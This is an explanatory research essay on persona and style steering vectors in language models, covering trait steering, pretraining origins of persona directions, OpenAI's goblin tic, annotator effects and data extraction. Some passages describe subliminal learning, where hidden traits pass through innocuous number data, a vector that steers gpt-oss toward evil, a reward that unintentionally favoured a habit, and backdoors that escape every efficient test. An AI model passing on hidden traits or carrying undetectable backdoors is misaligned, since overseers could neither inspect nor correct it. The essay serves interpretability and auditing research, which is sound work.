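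The researchers also steered Qwen with two generic traits at a time. In 40 of the 171 pairs, both traits scored more than 20 points lower than when each was steered alone, and all 40 consisted of two steerable traits. An investigator therefore can't assume that the effects of several vectors add up.

Zeng and colleagues interpret the map as a record of what post-training cultivated or suppressed. But they tested only the finished models, so the map does not show which defaults came from post-training. Running the same questions on Qwen3 8B Base would help to distinguish those defaults from ones that came from pretraining. The study also lacks a control with random vectors, and gpt-oss graded its own answers.

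### Why "intractable" may mean a failed extraction

A trait labeled "intractable" may be one that training has made the model resist, or one for which the investigator never obtained a good vector. The recipe averages over answers that show the trait, but gpt-oss refused to write any when the system prompt contained the word "evil". The refusal probably results from safety training, but it doesn't show that the model has no direction for evil or that the direction has no effect.

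Zeng and colleagues extracted the vector from a public version of gpt-oss that someone else had tuned to be amoral, then added it to the original model. The average score for evil reached 62 at the most responsive layer, with a standard deviation of 44. That is close to the largest deviation possible with that average, so most answers must have been either clearly evil or hardly evil. In some answers, the model began to reason towards harmful content and then returned to its safety policy.

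The researchers tried this transfer only for evil. Other traits may have been classed as intractable because the vector was poor, the steering was too weak or the questions were unsuitable. Steering gpt-oss towards humour lowered its humour score by 27 points, and a bad vector is a more likely explanation than training against jokes.

### Persona directions appear early in pretraining

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) examines when such directions form. The researchers extracted vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behaviour from 17 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so they described a character named Alex as malicious or kind and had the model continue a sentence such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet". They used a judge model to discard continuations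 that made no sense or didn't show the intended trait.

The first usable vectors appeared within 0.22% of pretraining. The directions may form even earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherent text. Steering toward evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while steering toward humour had little effect even at the end of pretraining.

The early vectors still worked on the finished Instruct model, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining (1 means the same direction). Results for Apertus 8B were broadly similar, but its first public checkpoint comes 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

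A trait can have more than one valid direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also extracted vectors for evil from dialogues and short stories. The three vectors had cosine similarities below 0.5 with one another, yet each raised the base model's evil score by an average of 10 to 13 points.

The researchers then applied the pretraining vectors to the post-training checkpoints and measured the steering effect, which is the trait score with steering minus the score without it.

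| Stage | Change in the steering effect | Explanation the researchers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Smaller for impolite, larger for the other three | Polite example answers; easier extraction from chat models |
| Preference tuning (DPO) | Smaller for evil and sycophantic | Preference pairs that discourage harmful content |
| Reinforcement learning | Slightly smaller | None |

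They conclude that pretraining creates the directions, that post-training changes how strongly the model expresses them, and that suppression happens mostly during preference tuning. The result for supervised fine-tuning is less reliable than the one for preference tuning, because the switch from stories about Alex to ordinary chat happens at the first tuned checkpoint. When the vector comes from the base model and stays the same, easier extraction can't explain a larger effect.

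"Suppression" here means that steering raises the trait score by less, which can happen even if the unsteered model shows more of the trait. For example, if steering raises one checkpoint's score from 10 to 60 and the next checkpoint's from 30 to 60, the effect falls from 50 to 30. This may have happened with sycophancy, because *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that DPO made Olmo 3 7B more sycophantic. The two papers define sycophancy differently, so the unsteered scores at each stage would be needed to settle the question.

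Finding a direction for sycophancy in a tuned model reveals almost nothing about the developer's choices, because the base model probably had one too. If the amount of sycophancy in the model's unsteered responses changes between checkpoints, that is better evidence that tuning affected the trait. The effect of steering can support this evidence but can't replace it.

### Directions for formality and contractions

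Traits like sycophancy affect what an answer claims, while surface style can change without changing the meaning. Style is easier to measure because a script can count contractions, but someone has to judge whether an answer is sycophantic. Style is also easier to mistake for another trait. Rude answers tend to be informal, so a vector for impoliteness may include some informality, and a model that starts writing "don't" more often could move along that vector without becoming ruder.

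Researchers have extracted several directions for style. *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Model* (2024) derived one from pairs of Shakespearean sentences and modern translations. *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (2024) steered between formal and informal writing, but at high strength the formal text broke down into "Upon having having having". *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) found sparse features for informal language and steered with them in several languages. Nghiem and colleagues extracted a formality direction, but used it only as part of a comparison set for their misalignment monitor.

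Nobody appears to have published a direction for contractions alone, though a small experiment could easily have been missed. The closest method is in *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which steers a model from one word to another, for example from "treasury" to "bank". The paper warns that if the two sets of texts used to compute the vector also differ in length or sentence structure, the vector may capture those differences instead. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) partly addresses this problem by rewriting a text's vocabulary or syntax while keeping its meaning.

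Contractions allow an even closer match. The investigator collects informal passages and makes a second copy of each with the contractions expanded. *Does It Capture STEL?* (2021) provides a suitable dictionary of contractions and their full forms. "Don't" always becomes "do not", but "I'd" can mean "I had", "I would" or "I should", so it is safer to use only negations. Both copies stop just before another possible contraction:

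- "I don't mind the rain, but I"
- "I do not mind the rain, but I"

The investigator takes the activations at the final "I" in each copy, averages them over several hundred pairs, and subtracts one average from the other. Both copies end in the same word, so the difference has to come from the earlier contraction. The copies also usually have the same number of tokens.

To test the vector, the investigator adds it to the activations on new passages and measures the odds of " don" against " do". A random vector of the same length serves as a control. If other informal words also become more likely, the investigator can make a second vector, v_f, from pairs that differ only in such words, and remove its direction from the contraction vector v_c:

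v_new = v_c − (v_c · v_f / ‖v_f‖²) v_f

If v_new still changes the odds of "don't" but leaves the other words alone, the model represents contractions at least partly separately from informality.

Base models very likely have such a direction, because an earlier "don't" helps predict the next one. To study tuning, the investigator would compute the vector from Olmo 3's base model, then measure the projection of every later checkpoint's activations onto it at the same positions in the same passages. If the projection dropped at the DPO checkpoint and the model also used fewer contractions, that would link the change in style to this direction.

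The matched sentences only show how a model continues someone else's text. The investigator should therefore also make a vector from answers the model writes when told to use or avoid contractions, and check whether it changes across checkpoints in the same way as the vector from the matched sentences.

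## Whether a habit was intended

An investigator can show that a model avoids "don't", that the habit lies in the weights and that it appeared during preference tuning, and still not know whether the developer intended it. The developer may have specified it, for example in a style guide for the people who write example answers. It may be a side effect of a reward meant for something else, such as politeness. The annotators who compared answers may have preferred formal English, or the habit may have come from another model whose answers were used as training data.

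Intentions affect a model's weights only through the training data, rewards and settings. Raters might choose "do not" over "don't" because they are following a guideline, or because they learned at school that contractions are bad English. If they make the same choices in both cases, the preference pairs are identical. Training on those pairs with the same settings and random seed then produces the same weights, so no one could tell the two cases apart by inspecting the weights.

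Habits with different origins may appear alongside different traits in a model, so an investigator can look for patterns that fit one origin better than another.

| Origin | Pattern that would fit | Another explanation for the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Specified by the developer | The habit matches a published description and holds across topics and prompts | Side effects can also spread to every kind of prompt |
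| Side effect of a reward | The habit is strongest in the tasks or personas that earned the reward | The developer wanted the style only there |
| Inherited from annotators | Other features of the annotators' variety of English appear with it | Formal prose shares many of those features |
| Copied from another model | That model's stock names and phrases appear with it | The developer chose that model for its style |

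A bare difference between developers, such as the gap in em dash use between Llama and DeepSeek models, fits all four rows.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

A developer's own records can settle much more. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked OpenAI to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

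GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase, and this time the company found that the mentions clustered in one setting. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response elsewhere:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

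The system prompt alone might have caused this, so OpenAI checked the role of training by comparing reinforcement learning answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with those words higher. OpenAI had wanted playfulness and had "unknowingly" rewarded mentions of goblins.

That reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI thinks later training reinforced the spread because model-written answers went back into the fine-tuning data. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and the investigation also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics. If this account is right, the habit began as a side effect of a reward in one model,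 and the next model copied it.

OpenAI investigated itself and did not publish the underlying data. It also does not report retraining a model without the reward, so the claim that the habit spread from the Nerdy training rests on the parallel rise. The evidence about the reward is stronger, because OpenAI compared scores for answers to the same problems.

These models are closed, but even with the weights an outsider could not have repeated that comparison. The outsider could count goblins, vary the system prompt and search for a goblin direction, but a weights-only release would not include the reward scores, reinforcement learning answers and fine-tuning data that led OpenAI to the cause. GPT-5.5 would have been especially misleading because it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. An outsider could easily have mistaken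 the habit for a general trait that someone had wanted.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids the model to talk about such creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. In Codex, the prompt is clear evidence that the developer did not want the habit, even though the weights still favor it.

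### What annotators may pass on

*Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi, 2026) is the only study that connects annotators to contractions. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3.1 a year later. Between the two releases, Scale AI's annotation platform, Remotasks, shut out its workers in Nigeria. Chooi reasons that Nigerian annotators may have helped to tune Llama 2 but probably not Llama 3.1. Chooi infers that Meta used Scale AI, considering it highly likely and pointing out that Meta later bought 49% of the company.

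Chooi had the base and tuned versions answer two standard sets of prompts and compared how often each pair of neighbouring words occurred in the answers, in Nigerian English and in US English. The Jensen-Shannon distance D between two such distributions runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The measure of interest is

G = D(model, US) − D(model, Nigerian)

A higher G means that the model is closer to Nigerian English relative to US English.

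| Model | Distance to Nigerian English | Distance to US English | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

Tuning raised G by 0.0033 in Llama 2 and lowered it by 0.0016 in Llama 3.1. Both shifts are tiny, and the paper lists the distances without error margins. Tuning moved both models away from both varieties of English. G rose in Llama 2 because the chat model moved less far from Nigerian English than from the other variety.

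Chooi concludes from a ranking of word pairs that tuning moved Llama 2 away from contractions and Llama 3.1 towards them. "It is" and "is not" are among the top ten pairs that link Llama 2 Chat with Nigerian English, while "it's a" and "it's not" are among the top ten that link Llama 3.1 Instruct with US English. But the score behind the ranking uses the difference between the two models' changes, so "it's a" would rank high if Llama 2 had lost it, if Llama 3.1 had gained it, or both. The contraction rate for each of the four models would show which happened, but the paper doesn't give it.

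The counts of "delve", a word many people associate with Nigerian English, also fit the theory poorly. Llama 2 Chat used it 7 times and Llama 3.1 Instruct 12 times in outputs of similar length, although Llama 3.1 is supposed to be the model without Nigerian annotators. Chooi considers these counts too small for conclusions. The models also differ in size and probably in fine-tuning data, and the two collections of human text may cover different subjects. Not all Nigerians avoid contractions; in a survey Chooi cites, 87% of students at one Nigerian college used them in writing.

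In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 medical abstracts before testing raters directly. The tuned version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base version. The researchers attribute such increases mainly to preference tuning, but the tuned version also went through supervised fine-tuning, which could equally be the cause.

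The researchers then made 30 pairs of abstracts with similar content and length, one with many of the words that tuning had boosted and one with few. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire annotators in the Global South. After they excluded inattentive participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 ratings favoured the version with more of the boosted words.

If every rating were independent, chance would rarely produce that share (p < 0.01). But each participant rated up to 20 pairs, so the ratings may not be independent. A second analysis allows for differences between participants and between texts, and the paper reports its result as highly significant too (z = 33.2). But that test compares the share with zero instead of the 50% expected by chance. The implied standard error is 0.524 / 33.2 ≈ 0.016, which puts the share about 1.5 standard errors above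 50% (p ≈ 0.13). The experiment therefore does not firmly establish a preference, though the preference may be real.

Even so slight a preference could have a visible effect after training. In the DPO formula, a model that fits the ratings exactly satisfies σ(βm) = 0.524, where m is the change in the log-odds of the preferred version. With β at 0.1, a typical value,

m = ln(0.524 / 0.476) / 0.1 ≈ 0.96

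so the odds of the wordier version rise by a factor of e^0.96, or about 2.6. A developer could read hundreds of rated pairs without noticing the preference and still end up with a model that overuses the words.

Juzek and Ward leave open whether the preference comes from who the raters are or from the task, in which people skimming unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality. Distinguishing the two would require repeating the experiment with raters from several countries. A developer's guidelines for annotators would also matter, but companies rarely publish them.

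### Copying a trait that the data never mentions

When a model trains on another model's answers, it usually picks up habits that anyone could count in those answers. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an exception, which they called subliminal learning. They used a system prompt to tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers. A "student" model that started from the same weights, but without the prompt, trained on these lists and afterwards named cats as its favourite animal more often.

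*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains this with two average differences in activations. The first, v_teacher, is the difference between the model's activations under the cat prompt and under a neutral one, computed much like a persona vector. The second is the difference between the student's activations and the original model's, as in the Activation Difference Lens.

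The cat prompt shifts the teacher's activations along v_teacher, which slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student that learns to predict those numbers acquires a shift in nearly the same direction. This shift also affects the student's answers about animals. Different models represent concepts along different directions, which explains why the transfer mostly fails unless teacher and student start from the same model.

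Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depends on the rank of the low-rank adapter and disappears when all the weights are tuned. In one experiment, it also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty one, not far above the original model's 8.9%. Blank and colleagues also saw the trait transfer only in low-rank tuning. Developers of commercial models usually tune all the weights, so if a model doesn't use "don't", it is much more likely to have learned this from training answers that visibly avoid the word than through subliminal learning.

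Where subliminal learning does occur, the trait can be easy to find in the weights. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, developed a "weight lens" that scores a candidate word w by how strongly the weight changes write along its direction:

s(w) = Σ_m ‖τ_wᵀ ΔW_m‖²

Here τ_w is the word's direction in the original model, scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over the matrices ΔW_m that write to the running activation. Among 12,688 English words, the hidden animal or colour ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all 30. Each student's weight change was low-rank and carried one simple trait. There is no comparable word to look for when the habit is a preference for "do not" over "don't".

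A correctly identified trait can still mislead inspectors about the instruction behind it. Students of teachers told to hate cats named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of their answers, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. Anyone inferring the instruction from these answers would have wrongly concluded that the cat-hating teachers were told to love cats. This did not happen with the colour crimson, and Amjith and colleagues report that the lens's rankings do reflect the teacher's attitude.

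An inspection that finds no planted behaviour does not rule one out. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted behaviours escape every efficient test, even with full access to the weights and training data.

### Intentions that are on record

Published specifications are the most direct evidence of intent, and they count for more if they predate the release. OpenAI has its Model Spec and Anthropic has described its character training, but few such documents cover details like contractions. An instruction to sound relaxed makes "don't" more likely even if contractions are never mentioned. Similarly, the Nerdy prompt included a request for playful language but no mention of goblins. A general statement can therefore show that a developer wanted a style without showing that it wanted every habit that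 came with it.

Researchers can study this gap in models whose intended traits are public. Models with planted biases, like the one in the auditing game, cover strange behaviours. For ordinary character traits, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to have eleven personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and nonchalant. They published the models, the data and each persona's "constitution", a handwritten list of about ten statements such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

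Training had two steps. In the first, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, read the constitution and answered prompts in character, while the model under training answered the same prompts without the constitution. DPO then trained the model to prefer GLM's answers to its own. In the second step, the model wrote 12,000 texts, either reflections on its character or conversations with itself, and then trained on them.

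The researchers measured the result by giving each model pairs of traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive". The model had to adopt one trait without naming it, and a judge guessed from the answer which one it had chosen. After training, the models chose the intended traits more often and their opposites less often, although the constitutions describe only what the assistant should be like. Maiya and colleagues take this to mean that the models learned the spirit of the constitution and not just its wording. It also means that an outsider who has only the weights could find many changed traits that appear nowhere in the developer's written intentions.

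The persistence of a habit also doesn't show whether it was intended. The researchers let the untuned Llama answer a question and then had a persona model continue the conversation. A classifier identified the persona with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.79 after the first training step and 0.95 after both. The intended character was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the training method.

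The published models could also be used to test whether a habit was specified or copied. GLM wrote the chosen answers for every persona, so its own habits could have entered all 33 models. GLM's style would be the likely cause if contractions became rarer in every persona, but the constitution would be a better explanation if they became more common only in the nonchalant models. In the study itself, the three models' rankings of the traits became much more alike after training on the loving constitution, with the average correlation rising from 0.44 to 0.87. The constitution may have caused this, but so may the GLM answers that all three models were trained on.

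### Recovering the tuning data

Most developers publish neither a constitution nor their training data, but a model can reproduce some of that data. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo 2 13B only the markers that open a user's turn. Developers typically introduce these markers in post-training, so the model tends to continue with text like its post-training data, first a question and then an answer.

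The researchers generated a million such texts and searched the 939,000 published fine-tuning examples for the closest match to each. They compared texts by their embeddings, vectors that represent meaning, and counted a similarity of at least 0.95 as memorised. They found at least ten times as much memorised data this way as by comparing letter by letter. In one match, a maths problem had the same question and solution as the original but different answer options. The two versions had a similarity of 0.986 by embedding and 0.699 by letters.

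The embedding is the better measure of content, but it is nearly useless for contractions, because "don't" and "do not" mean the same thing and a text with either would score about as high. A recovered answer could have the right content in the model's own style, so counting contractions in recovered answers may only measure the model's habit again. An investigator would need near-verbatim matches, and Barbero and colleagues found hardly any in the fine-tuning data.

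The method is more promising for finding instructions. If a model repeatedly produced user turns asking for formal prose without contractions, this would suggest that the developer had trained it on such requests. The investigator would have to compare several models, because such requests may be common in every developer's training data. Without a published dataset, the investigator also could not tell a memorised example from an invented one.

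Rewards are even harder to recover. The researchers also tested Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning on public problems, and it reproduced some of the training questions word for word. But the questions alone are not enough to work out how the developer scored the answers. If OpenAI had released the weights of its goblin models, this technique might have produced fine-tuning examples that mentioned goblins, but not the reward that favoured goblins.

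An open dataset removes most of these problems, and it can contain direct signs of editing. Developers often start from public collections. If the original collection has thousands of contractions and the developer's copy has "do not" in the same places, somebody must have changed them, by hand or with a script. A low rate of contractions in newly written answers is weaker evidence, since it could reflect the habits of the person or model that wrote them.

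### Retraining without the suspected ingredient

Retraining is the direct test of whether an ingredient caused a habit, and Blank and colleagues used it to study subliminal learning. They kept the teacher's trait prompt but removed the direction v_teacher from its activations while it wrote the numbers. Students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the trait. When the researchers instead dropped the prompt and added v_teacher, the trait transferred. The two experiments show that this direction accounts for most of the effect.

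For contractions in Olmo 3, the ingredient might be the GPT-4.1 answers in the fine-tuning data or the preference pairs that favour "do not". Testing this would take several training runs with the ingredient and several without it, because the contraction rate also varies by chance. Repeating the training on one dataset isn't enough, because Nief and colleagues found in their wolf and cat experiments that the random seed used to generate the data mattered much more than the training seed.

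An ingredient may contribute to the habit even if removing it changes the rate only slightly. If the fine-tuning answers and the preference pairs both discourage "don't", either may be enough to produce the habit, so the investigator would also have to remove both together. Replacing "do not" with "don't" in the GPT-4.1 answers changes only the habit under study, whereas deleting all of those answers would also remove much of the model's knowledge of how to be an assistant.

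A successful experiment identifies the cause of a habit, but the developer may not have known about that cause. The Olmo 3 team filtered its preference pairs by length, and outsiders know why only because the team's report gives the reason. Without the report, the filter could look like a way to save computing time. Developers can also decide to keep an accidental habit. If a team noticed before release that its model never wrote "don't" and left it that way because testers liked the formal tone, the habit would have become deliberate without any change to the weights.
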